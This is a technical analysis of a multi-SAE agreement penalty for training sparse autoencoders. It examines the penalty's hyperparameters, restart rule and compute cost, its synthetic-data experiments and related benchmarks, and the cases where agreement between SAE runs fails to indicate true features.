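Marks and colleagues worried that the penalty might make an SAE with a small *k* too similar to one with a large *k*, and so less sparse. They measured the L2 distance between the decoder matrices (the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries) and found that SAEs trained with MFR tended to be further apart than the baselines. This result isn't good evidence either way, because the distance depends on the arbitrary order of the latents. If one SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another has the same two in the opposite order, their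 MMCS is 1 and the penalty is zero, but the L2 distance is 2.

### Choosing α and phasing in the penalty

Marks and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3 on synthetic data. No fixed value would suit every dataset, because the reconstruction loss depends on the size of the activations and the cosine does not. If all activations were ten times as large, the reconstruction loss would be about a hundred times as large for the same relative error, but the penalty would stay the same.

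For GPT-2 Small, they chose $\alpha$ so that the penalty and the reconstruction loss were equal at the start of training. With 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions, the initial MMCS is about 0.13, so the penalty starts at about 0.87$\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is about 1.15 times the initial reconstruction loss. For the EEG data, they set $\alpha$ equal to the initial reconstruction loss, which is nearly the same rule.

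The two terms are balanced only at the start of training. The reconstruction loss then falls while $\alpha$ stays fixed, so the penalty becomes the larger term unless agreement also improves. If the reconstruction loss fell to 1% of its initial value, the terms would be equal again only at an MMCS of about 0.991. Even then, their gradients, which determine the weight updates, could differ. The rule is a sensible way to set the scale of $\alpha$, but it doesn't guarantee that reconstruction will influence the weights more than the penalty does.

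On GPT-2 Small and EEG, the penalty also starts at zero and rises to full strength over the first 100 steps, following a cosine curve. In the usual form of this warm-up, the weight at step *t* is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi t}{100}\right),$$

which is 15% of $\alpha$ at step 25, 50% at step 50 and 85% at step 75. Marks and colleagues report that the warm-up could prevent features from becoming too similar early on. It also let them use an $\alpha$ large enough to make the SAEs converge later without raising the reconstruction loss.

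An early penalty could do harm because the size of its gradient is proportional to $\sin\theta$, which is largest for perpendicular directions. At the start of training, a latent has a cosine of about 0.13 with its nearest counterpart, so $\sin\theta$ is 0.99. At a cosine of 0.95, it is only 0.31. Without a warm-up, the penalty would pull hardest when the nearest counterpart is just the closest of many random directions.

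It is less clear that 100 steps of warm-up are enough. With batches of 500 tokens, the warm-up on GPT-2 Small covers 50,000 of the run's 2 million tokens. In one SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained, hardly any latents matched those of a longer run even after 5 million tokens. They used a different model and matching rule, but the comparison suggests that the penalty reaches full strength long before most latents have settled.

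### When an SAE restarts

The restart rule comes from a pattern in the synthetic runs. Marks and colleagues noticed that some latents were similar across SAEs but matched no input feature, and were active less often than the others. Some runs had about 15 of these latents per SAE and others about 5, with nothing in between. Since the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) were the same, they attributed the difference to the initial weights. They could identify the better starts by counting inactive latents, often within 100 steps.

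They give one example of a measure for this, printed as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathbf{W}x_i - (k/N)|}{k/N},$$

where *N* now stands for the number of latents. Taken literally, the formula doesn't work, because $\mathbf{W}x_i$ is a list of raw activations for one input, whereas *k*/*N* is a frequency. Their description makes the intention clear enough. If all latents were equally active, each would be among the *k* largest on a fraction *k*/*N* of inputs, and the measure is the average relative deviation from that. Writing *m* for the number of latents and $p_i$ for the fraction of inputs on which latent *i* is active, it becomes

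$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|p_i - k/m|}{k/m}.$$

As printed, the rule restarts an SAE when the measure *D* equals 1. *D* would almost never equal exactly 1, so the rule is probably meant to restart an SAE when *D* is at least 1. The paper also refers elsewhere to exceeding a threshold.

Suppose an SAE has eight latents and *k* = 2, so that equal use would make each latent active on 25% of inputs:

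| How often the latents are active | Inactive latents | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| All eight on 25% of inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Six on 33%, two never | 2 | 0.5 |
| Four on 50%, four never | 4 | 1 |
| Two on 75%, six on 8.3% | 0 | 1 |

If the active latents are used equally, *D* is twice the fraction of inactive ones, so it reaches the threshold of 1 when half of the latents are inactive. In the last row, *D* is also 1 even though no latents are inactive. This is possible because *D* measures how unevenly latents are used, and inactivity is only one cause of unevenness.

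This limits where the threshold can apply. In general, *D* is twice the difference between the share of all activity that comes from latents with above-average frequency and the share of latents that they make up. If 10% of latents accounted for 80% of the activity, *D* would be 1.4, even if every latent was useful. Frequencies this uneven are plausible for language, where Song and colleagues found latents whose frequencies differed more than a thousandfold. A threshold of 1 could then repeatedly reject good SAEs. Marks and colleagues give this threshold for synthetic data. For their GPT-2 training, they report settings for the penalty but none for restarts.

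They also report that every measure of inactivity they tried identified the better starts. Someone reproducing the synthetic experiment could therefore simply count the latents that have never been active.

Restarts take little compute. Each synthetic run processes 100 million examples in batches of 10,000, which takes 10,000 steps, so an attempt abandoned after 100 steps uses 1% of the steps in a full run. If half of all starts failed, each SAE would need one extra attempt on average.

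The rule doesn't compare SAEs with each other, so it would work just as well for a single one. Only the penalty trains SAEs to agree, which is why any gain from MFR as a whole has to be divided between the rule and the penalty.

### What the method costs

Marks and colleagues say the main drawback is having to train additional SAEs. Someone who wants SAEs at five levels of sparsity would train five anyway, but someone who needs only one has to train four extra.

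The penalty has a cost of its own, because finding each nearest counterpart requires the cosine of every latent in one SAE with every latent in the other. With *m* latents in *d* dimensions, that is about *m*²*d* multiplications per pair. For a batch of *B* inputs, the encoder and decoder of one SAE need about *mdB* multiplications each. The ratio of all pairwise comparisons to all forward passes is therefore

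$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}N(N-1) \, m^2 d}{2N \, m d B} = \frac{(N-1)\,m}{4B}.$$

For the five SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 3,072 latents, 768 dimensions and a batch of 500, the forward passes take about 11.8 billion multiplications per step. The ten comparisons take about 72.5 billion, which is roughly six times as many. Altogether, a step takes about 36 times as many multiplications as a forward pass of one SAE. The ratio varies a lot between the three experiments:

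| Data | SAEs | Latents in each | Batch size | Comparisons relative to forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2 | 512 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 3,072 | 500 | 6.1 |
| EEG | 5 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4.0 |

These figures leave out the backward passes and assume that the decoder multiplies by every latent, including those that TopK has set to zero. Skipping the zeros would almost halve the compute needed for the forward passes and so nearly double the ratio.

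The extra work hardly matters at this scale. Training all ten GPT-2 SAEs, five with MFR and five without, took about two hours on one graphics processor. But the computation needed for the comparisons grows with the square of the SAEs' width, while the computation for a forward pass grows linearly. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, the size Paulo and Belrose used, have about 1.1 billion cosines between them, which take up 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. For two SAEs with 16 million latents each, like the largest one Gao and colleagues trained, the cosines would take up about a petabyte. Computing them in blocks would avoid storing them all at once but wouldn't reduce the number of multiplications.

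Larger batches would reduce the compute the penalty takes per input, because it needs computing only once per step regardless of batch size. One could also compute it only every few steps, or only for a random sample of latents. Marks and colleagues tried neither, though they hope future work will find less compute-intensive ways to use the similarity between SAEs.

### Where the idea comes from

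Marks and colleagues group MFR with other methods that train several models to agree. Most of those methods address a shortage of labelled data, whereas MFR is meant to stop sparse autoencoders from learning features that are not in the input.

Co-training is one of the earliest methods for training models to agree. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) used it to identify the home pages of university courses, starting from only 12 labelled examples. They trained one classifier on the words of each page and another on the words of the links pointing to it. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four pages it was most confident about, and both then trained on the enlarged set. The combined classifiers had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 examples alone.

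Blum and Mitchell also proved that agreement of this kind can improve a weak classifier using unlabelled data alone. Their proof assumes that the two descriptions of a page are independent once its label is fixed. The first classifier's mistakes then amount to random noise in the second's labels, which many learning algorithms can cope with. They point out that if the two descriptions are always identical, one may provide no useful information about the other. The proof therefore doesn't support MFR, because its SAEs all receive the same vectors and differ only in their initial weights and sometimes in *k*.

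Mutual learning is closer to MFR, because its networks train in parallel on the same data from different initial weights. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, trained *K* image classifiers together, each with the loss

$$L_k = L_{C_k} + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbf{p}_l \,\|\, \mathbf{p}_k).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct labels. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's class probabilities $\mathbf{p}_k$ are from those of each other network. The factor 1/(*K* − 1) keeps the total weight of the second term the same for any number of networks *K*, unlike the factor in MFR. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, two networks with the same architecture each reached 69.0% accuracy when trained alone, and 71.2% and 70.8% when trained together.

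In both of these methods, the models agree on predictions. Comparing reconstructions, the nearest equivalent for SAEs, would be of little use because every SAE is already trained to reproduce the same input. Reconstructions can also agree perfectly while the directions differ, as in the earlier example with *k* = 2. An agreement penalty for SAEs therefore has to act on something inside them, and MFR uses the weights.

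Weights can also converge when models train on each other's outputs. *Optimization of the Asymptotic Property of Mutual Learning Involving an Integration Mechanism* (2007) describes two linear perceptrons (networks that compute a single weighted sum) whose weight vectors tend to move towards the midpoint between their starting positions, much like $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ above. Both had first learned from the same teacher network, so this movement combined what each had learned, whereas two SAEs near the start of training have little to combine.

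Zhang and colleagues argue that initially untrained networks don't settle on a shared mistake because each trains mainly on the correct labels, and that the extra information comes from the probabilities the networks assign to the other classes. MFR has no labels, so only the reconstruction loss can prevent shared mistakes, and it fails to do so in the two-dimensional example with *k* = 1.

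## Does the agreement penalty recover more true features in synthetic data?

The agreement penalty pulls correct and incorrect directions towards each other equally, so only an experiment can show whether it helps SAEs find the input features. Marks and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where they knew all the input features and could compare each latent with them.

### How the data is built

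The generator works as follows:

1. Draw every entry of a matrix with 256 rows and 512 columns from a standard normal distribution. Each column is an input feature.
2. Give feature *j* a probability proportional to 0.99^*j*, so that features with a higher index are rarer.
3. Divide the features into 12 groups of equal size, in order of index.
4. For each example, pick one group at random, then pick *K* = 3 features from it according to their probabilities.
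5. Multiply each of these features by a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and add them up.

The groups are meant to make some features occur together, as they presumably do in a language model. Marks and colleagues generated 100 million examples and trained SAEs with 512 latents, one for each input feature. The baseline SAEs minimised only the reconstruction loss. Training one SAE took about six minutes on a single GPU.

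The design follows *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the AI safety company Conjecture. They also used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They thought an SAE might reconstruct such data well without finding the features, and were surprised when a simple one with an L1 penalty found nearly all of them. It did so over an almost tenfold range of penalty strengths, and with up to eight times as many latents as features.

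The 2022 report also contains an early form of the agreement idea. It argues that two SAEs that learn the same dictionary have probably both learned the right one, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. The report used the MMCS between SAEs of different sizes to look for good settings without knowing the true features. This worked on synthetic data, but on a small language model the SAEs agreed much less. As one remedy, the report suggests training several SAEs from different initial weights and averaging their most similar features. MFR instead makes the SAEs' features more similar during training.

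The two generators differ in how they choose the active features. Conjecture drew correlated random numbers for all 512 features at once, so any two features could be correlated, and the number of active features varied across examples. Marks and colleagues used the groups instead, which causes some problems discussed below.

### Do latents that agree match true features?

Marks and colleagues first tested, on two baseline SAEs, whether latents that agree across SAEs are more likely to match input features. For each latent, they measured its cosine similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE and to its closest input feature. The correlation between these two similarities was 0.625, so latents that agreed across SAEs tended to match an input feature. Similarity across SAEs accounted for about 39% of the variance in similarity to the input features.

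Geometry guarantees some of this correlation. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same feature, the angle between them is at most 52°, so their cosine with each other is at least 0.62. Latents that match the same feature must therefore agree to some extent. The hypothesis is the converse, that latents that agree also match a true feature. Counting the latents that agree without matching any true feature tests this.

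Agreement was misleading for some latents, the rarely active ones that led Marks and colleagues to the restart rule. In the plot of the two similarities, these form a cluster of about 15 or about 5 latents per SAE (3% or 1% of the dictionary), so such cases were rare on this dataset.

The cluster is odd because a latent that had been inactive since the start would still point in roughly its initial random direction, and two random directions in 256 dimensions are rarely alike. Something must have moved these latents the same way in both SAEs before they became mostly inactive. One possible cause is the mean of the data, which isn't zero because all strengths are positive. The SAEs have no decoder bias to represent the mean, so some latents may have turned towards or away from it. Marks and colleagues don't offer an explanation, and nobody seems to have tested this one.

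Marks and colleagues attribute the larger clusters to the initial weights, which had a lasting effect on the dictionary in their experiment. Initial weights mattered less in earlier work on similar data. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* (2023) started SAEs from directions estimated from the data, which raised their initial MMCS with the true features from below 0.30 to about 0.65. But this cut the time needed to reach 0.99 by at most about 10%.

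### What restarts and the penalty each contribute

Restarting SAEs that had too many inactive latents raised the correlation slightly, from 0.625 to 0.668. The difference would be only about 1.7 standard errors even if all 1,024 latents in a pair of SAEs were independent data points, and they aren't, because each latent shares its similarity score with its partner. Each correlation also comes from a single pair of SAEs. Training a hundred SAEs at six minutes each would have taken ten hours and shown how much the correlation varies between pairs.

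The cluster was gone when training used both restarts and the penalty. This counts in favour of the method, because the penalty could easily have made the cluster larger by pulling spurious latents together. It is harder to tell how much the penalty contributed. Marks and colleagues write that restarts consistently avoided the cluster, which would have left the penalty nothing to remove. But they also write that the better starts still had about 5 such latents, in which case the penalty removed at most about 5 of 512 latents.

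To measure recovery, they plotted the MMCS between the decoder directions and the input features for three SAEs: a baseline, one with a good start, and one trained with full MFR. They report that MFR recovers more of the input features, but they don't state by how much. Removing the cluster can't account for a large gain. If 15 latents went from a chance-level cosine of 0.19 to a perfect match, the MMCS of the whole dictionary would rise by

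$$\frac{15 \times (1 - 0.19)}{512} \approx 0.024.$$

Any gain beyond that would have to come from the other latents moving closer to their features.

Marks and colleagues define MMCS as an average over latents, so duplicate latents can raise it. In 2022, Conjecture averaged over the true features instead, which measures recovery better, although Conjecture noted in its report that this score ignores redundant copies.

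The clearest comparison between the penalty and restarts uses reconstruction loss. When restarts were used in both cases, adding the penalty changed the final loss by 2.4%. Even if the whole difference is an improvement, it is small, and an autoencoder can reconstruct data well with the wrong features. Marks and colleagues report no result for the penalty without restarts, so it's also unclear whether the penalty could replace them.

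The evidence for restarts is better than the evidence for the penalty. Restarts deal with a specific fault that Marks and colleagues observed in several runs and could detect early. The evidence for the penalty is a plot of three SAEs, the last few latents of a cluster, and a 2.4% difference in loss.

### Three features or 36?

The description of the data is inconsistent. In the steps above, each example has three active features, all from one group. But Marks and colleagues also state that each example has 36, and they set *k* to 36 to match. They may have picked three features from each of the 12 groups, which would give 36, instead of three from a single group.

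The choice changes what the experiment tests. The following table assumes that all features are equally common, which is nearly true, as shown below.

| | Three features from one group | Three features from each of 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per example | 3 | 36 |
| How often a given feature is active | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| The same, when another feature in its group is active | 4.8% | 4.8% |
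| The same, when a feature in another group is active | 0% in that example, unless both groups are the same | 7.0% |
| *k* = 36 is | 12 times too high | correct |

If only one group is active, features in the same group occur together about eight times as often as they would by chance, which is the kind of correlation Marks and colleagues wanted. But then 33 of the 36 latents the SAE has to activate are for absent features, so the experiment tests the penalty with a badly chosen *k*.

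If all 12 groups are active, *k* is right but the correlations are wrong. Each group always supplies exactly three features, so each active feature leaves fewer places for the others in its group. Features in the same group then occur together slightly less often than by chance, and features in different groups are independent. The data would therefore lack the positive correlations that encourage an SAE to merge features into one latent.

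With 36 active features, the task is also harder than it looks. Suppose that an SAE has already learned all the true directions, scaled to length 1. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/16 in size, so every active feature adds a little to the activation of every other latent. The average squared strength is 1/3, so the total interference on a latent has a standard deviation of about

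$$\sqrt{36 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{256}} \approx 0.22.$$

The strengths range from 0 to 1, so many active features are too weak to stand out. By a rough calculation, the 36 largest activations would include only about 21 of the features that are present, along with 15 that are absent. A dictionary of true directions therefore reconstructs this data imperfectly, and training may find a different dictionary with a lower loss. That would be a problem for MFR, which relies on the reconstruction loss to keep the penalty from changing correct directions.

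### Missing and overly common features

The 512 features can't be divided equally into 12 groups. If the code rounds down to 42 features per group, the last eight features belong to no group and never occur. No SAE could learn them, so the highest possible MMCS, averaged over features, would be about 0.987. The SAEs would also have eight more latents than there are features to find. The cluster is about that size, so the surplus latents could explain part of it, but not why its size depends on the initial weights. If the code instead makes some groups larger than others, every feature occurs and this problem doesn't arise.

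Choosing the group first also makes the features much more equal in frequency than the decay of 0.99 suggests. Across all 512 features, that decay would make the most common feature about 170 times as common as the rarest. But the probabilities only affect the choice of features within a group, where the ratio is about 0.99⁻⁴¹ ≈ 1.5. The first feature in the last group is as common as the first feature in the first group, even though its nominal probability is about a hundred times smaller. This holds whether one group is active or all 12, provided that the groups are equally likely.

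The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about rare features, which SAEs have the most trouble with. Sharkey and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that the frequencies in their own data might not vary enough, and that this was one possible reason why the language model behaved differently.

### Larger benchmarks

Researchers have since built synthetic tests that come closer to language models. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 features per dimension, compared with two in the data of Marks and colleagues. On average, 34 features are active at a time. Feature frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%, and correlated random numbers determine which features are active, much as in the 2022 design. Most features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only if "animal" is.

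The benchmark measures recovery in three ways:

- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** is the PW-MCC of Song and colleagues (an average cosine under one-to-one matching) with the true features in place of a second SAE.
- **Uniqueness** is the number of different features that are the closest match of some latent, divided by the number of latents. If 100 latents have only 80 closest features between them, it is 0.8.
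- **F1** measures whether a latent is active at the right times. Precision *P* is the share of a latent's activations on which its feature is present, and recall *R* is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

F1 reveals faults that a comparison of directions misses. A latent can have exactly the right direction but, because of absorption, fail to activate on half of its feature's occurrences. Its cosine similarity with the feature is then 1, but with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, its F1 is only 0.67. Marks and colleagues didn't measure F1 or anything like it, so such a latent would have counted as a full success in their test.

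*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds artificial SAEs with known faults to the same benchmark. One has a decoder made of the 4,096 most common true features and an encoder that returns their exact strengths, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. Another is a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among its latents. Shuffling doesn't change the MCC because the set of directions stays the same, but most latents now write a direction unrelated to what activates them. Tied weights protect MFR from this fault.

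The standard setting gives SAEs 4,096 latents, far fewer than there are features, because SAEs on language models are probably also too small to represent every feature. *SynthSAEBench* compares five designs at seven levels of sparsity, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must be able to reconstruct the input without the later ones, do best at recovering the features, with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels reach 0.97, so the data contains information that the SAEs fail to extract.

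Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. Reducing the number of dimensions, which made features overlap more, improved these SAEs' reconstruction but worsened their recovery of true features. The 2.4% improvement in reconstruction loss in the experiment by Marks and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that the penalty helps SAEs find features.

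The other result is that when the strengths of active features varied more than in the standard data, every design had a higher MCC but a lower F1, because the directions became easier to learn while weak activations became harder to tell from interference. In the standard data, the average strength of a feature is between 4 and 5 and most strengths are close to it, so there is a clear gap between active and inactive. The strengths in the data of Marks and colleagues vary a lot, from 0 to 1, so a test on that data that measures only directions may overstate how well the latents work.

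TopK, the design that MFR uses, is not among those five, but Korznikov and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark. Their MMCS averages over the true features:

| Design | *k* | Variance explained | MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 89.7% | 0.644 |
| TopK | 100 | 94.7% | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 79.9% | 0.322 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 89.1% | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 77.3% | 0.309 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 84.0% | 0.375 |

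TopK did best at both values of *k*, but a penalty could still improve on it by much more than a small margin. Matryoshka SAEs scored low here, although they led in *SynthSAEBench*. The two studies used different training settings and measures, so a penalty tested on this benchmark would need a baseline trained in exactly the same way.

### What an agreement penalty would face there

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the benchmark that is closer to the experiment of Marks and colleagues, with 16,384 latents for the 16,384 features. It reports MCC, average F1, and F1 for the rarest quarter of the features. Averaged over three seeds, the paper's own method, BeFOND, scored higher on all three measures than every SAE it was compared with.

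BeFOND has no encoder. It estimates which features are present over several rounds, and in each round features that already explain part of the input suppress overlapping ones. This addresses the kind of interference that would make TopK choose 15 wrong latents out of 36 in the calculation above. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active, so the dictionary learns rare features slowly. BeFOND rescales the updates, and Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the dictionary then learns rare and common features at the same rate.

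None of these studies trained SAEs with an agreement penalty, so its effect on large synthetic data is unknown. Compute would not be much of an obstacle to testing it. For two SAEs with 4,096 latents each and the benchmark's batch size of 1,024, comparing all the directions takes about as many multiplications as the forward passes. One SAE without the penalty trains in 15 to 20 minutes.

The penalty could matter most for rare features. Its gradient on a latent doesn't depend on how often the latent is active, whereas the average gradient of the reconstruction loss does. With an 800-fold range of frequencies, the penalty would be up to about 800 times stronger, relative to the reconstruction loss, for the rarest features than for the most common ones. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't change this, because it rescales the sum of the two gradients and leaves their ratio the same. If one SAE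 had found a rare feature, the penalty might help the other find it sooner. But it could also move the first SAE away from the feature, and the reconstruction loss would do little to prevent this. Neither effect would be visible in the data of Marks and colleagues, where frequencies differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

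## When does agreement mislead?

Agreement between SAEs is neither sufficient nor necessary for a latent to match an input feature. SAEs trained from different seeds can all learn the same incorrect direction, and they can represent the same real structure with different latents. Nobody has tested MFR for either problem, so the conclusions about MFR below are inferences from experiments on other SAEs.

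### The penalty ignores where shared directions point

The agreement penalty is zero whenever all the SAEs have the same dictionary, whether or not that dictionary is correct. The penalty depends only on the angles between directions in different SAEs. Applying the same rotation to every dictionary leaves those angles unchanged, so the penalty stays the same even if no latent still matches an input feature.

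For example, let the input features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and take two SAEs with two latents each, tied weights, no bias and *k* = 2. As in the earlier example with *k* = 2, any two perpendicular unit vectors then reconstruct every input exactly. Suppose SAE A has the correct directions and those of SAE B are off by 40°. The penalty turns the two dictionaries towards each other at the same rate, and the reconstruction loss stays at zero throughout, so nothing holds A in place. They meet at 20°:

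| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between A and B | 0.77 | 1 |
| Agreement penalty | 0.23α | 0 |
| Reconstruction loss of each SAE | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine between A and the input features | 1 | 0.94 |
| Cosine between B and the input features | 0.77 | 0.94 |

Averaging can still help, because B gains more than A loses. If the errors of different runs scatter around the correct directions, pulling the runs together cancels some of the error. But if the loss pushes every run to the same side of the correct directions, the average is wrong too, and the penalty doesn't correct it.

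### A small *k* pushes every run towards mixtures

One cause of such a shared error is a *k* that is too small. As in the earlier example with *k* = 1, the SAE can then lower its loss by mixing features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove this first for two perpendicular features and an SAE with two latents, tied weights, no bias and *k* = 1. In their numerical example, 40% of inputs contain only $\mathbf{f}_1$, 40% contain both features and 20% contain neither, and every active feature has strength 1. They fix the second latent at $\mathbf{f}_2$ and give the first the direction $w\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (1-w)\,\mathbf{f}_2$, scaled to length 1. If the first latent is the active one on every input that isn't empty, the expected loss is

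$$L(w) = \frac{0.4\,(1-w)^2 + 0.4\,(1-2w)^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}.$$

| Direction of the first latent | Error on $\mathbf{f}_1$ alone | Error on both features | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), correct (*w* = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.83, 0.55), mixed (*w* = 0.6) | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| (0.71, 0.71), diagonal (*w* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

The mixed direction reduces the loss by more than 60%. The lowest possible value, 0.153, is at *w* ≈ 0.62.

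Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then extend the proof to any number of perpendicular features. They turn the latent for feature *i* slightly towards another feature *j*, by adding $\varepsilon\,\mathbf{f}_j$ to its direction. Let *A* be the event that latent *i* is active and feature *j* is present, but TopK has cut latent *j*. With feature strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, the slope of the loss at the correct dictionary is

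$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,\Pr(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A].$$

On inputs in *A*, latent *i* supplies a little of the missing feature, which lowers the error in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On other inputs, the change adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. The correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, because an arbitrarily small change lowers the loss. In the two-feature example, the slope of the loss at $\varepsilon = 0$ is −0.8, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ reduces the loss from 0.4 to about 0.325.

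The proof requires only that some inputs have more than *k* active features. If the number of active features varies between inputs, a TopK SAE can meet this condition even when *k* equals the average number, although the gain from mixing may then be tiny.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments show the same effect in training. In one, five features in 20 dimensions were each present 40% of the time, so an average of two were active, and feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the others. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which allow the average number of active latents to be fractional. When the average was 2, the SAE learned the features perfectly. When it was 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary even though it started there. The latents for features 1 to 4 all acquired a component of feature 0, which was negative when the correlations were negative.

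In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were active at a time. An SAE limited to 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the correct dictionary's 4.88 under the same limit, but every latent in the SAE mixed features. With a limit of 18, which is too high, the SAE also mixed features but learned many correct latents.

The theorem predicts mixing whenever features occur together, even if they're uncorrelated, but the trained SAEs in the experiment didn't mix uncorrelated features at all. A likely reason is that those SAEs have a decoder bias, which can absorb the average contribution of a missing feature, while the theorem assumes no bias. The SAEs of Marks and colleagues have no decoder bias, so they may mix even uncorrelated features.

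### Leaving the correct dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that training moves away from the correct dictionary whatever the initial weights, but different seeds could still reach different mixtures. In the two-feature example, $\mathbf{f}_2$ never occurs alone, so a latent fixed at $\mathbf{f}_2$ is of little use. If both latents can move, the best pair is (1, 0) and the diagonal, as before. But a run can also get stuck with one latent at (0.85, 0.53) and the other at $\mathbf{f}_2$. The latent at $\mathbf{f}_2$ then never has the largest activation, so it gets no gradient.

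An agreement penalty between a stuck run and a run with the best pair could free the stuck run by turning its inactive latent towards the diagonal. The reconstruction loss would fall and agreement would rise, so the result would look like a success on every measure available for a language model, even though both SAEs would then contain a latent that matches neither feature.

Marks and colleagues' synthetic experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because its *k* of 36 was either correct or too high, depending on how you read the description of the data. On GPT-2 Small, their five SAEs each used a different *k*, from 6 to 30, so at most one value was right. Since mixing gets worse as *k* falls further below the right value, the penalty might pull the less mixed SAEs towards the more mixed ones, or do the reverse. We would need an experiment to find out which.

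Nobody knows the right *k* for the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used, which have 3,072 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate about 200 for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, partly from how well single latents and small groups of them serve as classifiers. A narrower SAE should need a smaller *k*, so their estimate doesn't apply directly to SAEs with 3,072 latents.

Agreement would be a poor guide for choosing *k*. The GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues had more stable latents at smaller *k*. If the right *k* was above the range they tried, lowering *k* made the SAEs more reproducible but also more mixed.

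A measure within a single SAE can catch some mixtures that agreement between SAEs misses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine over all pairs of latents in the same dictionary. If the features are perpendicular but each latent has a component of 0.3 along one common feature, every pair has a cosine of 0.09 instead of 0. Two SAEs with this fault would agree perfectly, but both averages would be higher. In synthetic data, the average was lowest at the correct number of active latents, *k*. On language models the minimum can be broad, so the measure is better at ruling out a *k* that is far too low than at finding the best one.

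### Composed features show when comparing runs can help

An L1 penalty can favour incorrect directions too. Anders and colleagues built data from two sets of two features, such as two shapes and two colours, with each input containing one feature from each set. A small network compressed these four features into two dimensions. It stored each set as a pair of opposite directions, with the two pairs at right angles. Anders and colleagues trained five SAEs on these two-dimensional representations. All five tended to learn diagonal directions, which combine a feature from each set, and only one found any of the true features.

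The diagonals are arguably the real features of this first dataset, because both features of an input always have the same strength, so every point lies on a diagonal (see *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*). If both strengths are *A*, reconstructing the point takes a total activation of 2*A* with the true directions, but only √2*A* ≈ 1.41*A* with a diagonal.

In the second dataset, the two strengths were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The points now fill a square, and its sides still reveal the true directions, since the two coordinates are independent only along them. The SAEs nonetheless learned the diagonals even more cleanly, because the diagonals have a lower average L1 penalty. For strengths *a* and *b*, the penalty is *a* + *b* with the true directions, which averages 1, and √2 times the larger of *a* and *b* with the diagonals, which averages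 0.94. The difference is only 6%, but it is the same for every seed, so runs that find the best solution will agree on composed features.

The result changes if many inputs contain only one feature. When Anders and colleagues raised that share to 75%, more SAEs found the true features, though not reliably. If the features keep the same arrangement in two dimensions, the average loss is about 0.63 for the true directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. The correct answer now has the lower loss, so the runs that miss it have probably got stuck. Comparing runs could help here, because a run that has found the true features differs from the stuck ones and also has a lower loss.

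Agreement can help with errors that vary between runs, but not with errors that the loss itself favours. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the SAE with the lowest loss is correct and unique, apart from the order of its latents, when the features are so sparse that almost every input contains only one. The proof also requires one latent per feature and feature directions that are all at least 90° apart. Under these conditions, any two SAEs that reach the minimum agree because both are correct.

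When features are less sparse, SAEs can agree on the correct directions and still have the wrong activations. In one example from Cui and colleagues, two features point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, so they largely cancel and leave only 0.2 along the first direction. An SAE with exactly the right directions then gives 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and it would do so with every seed.

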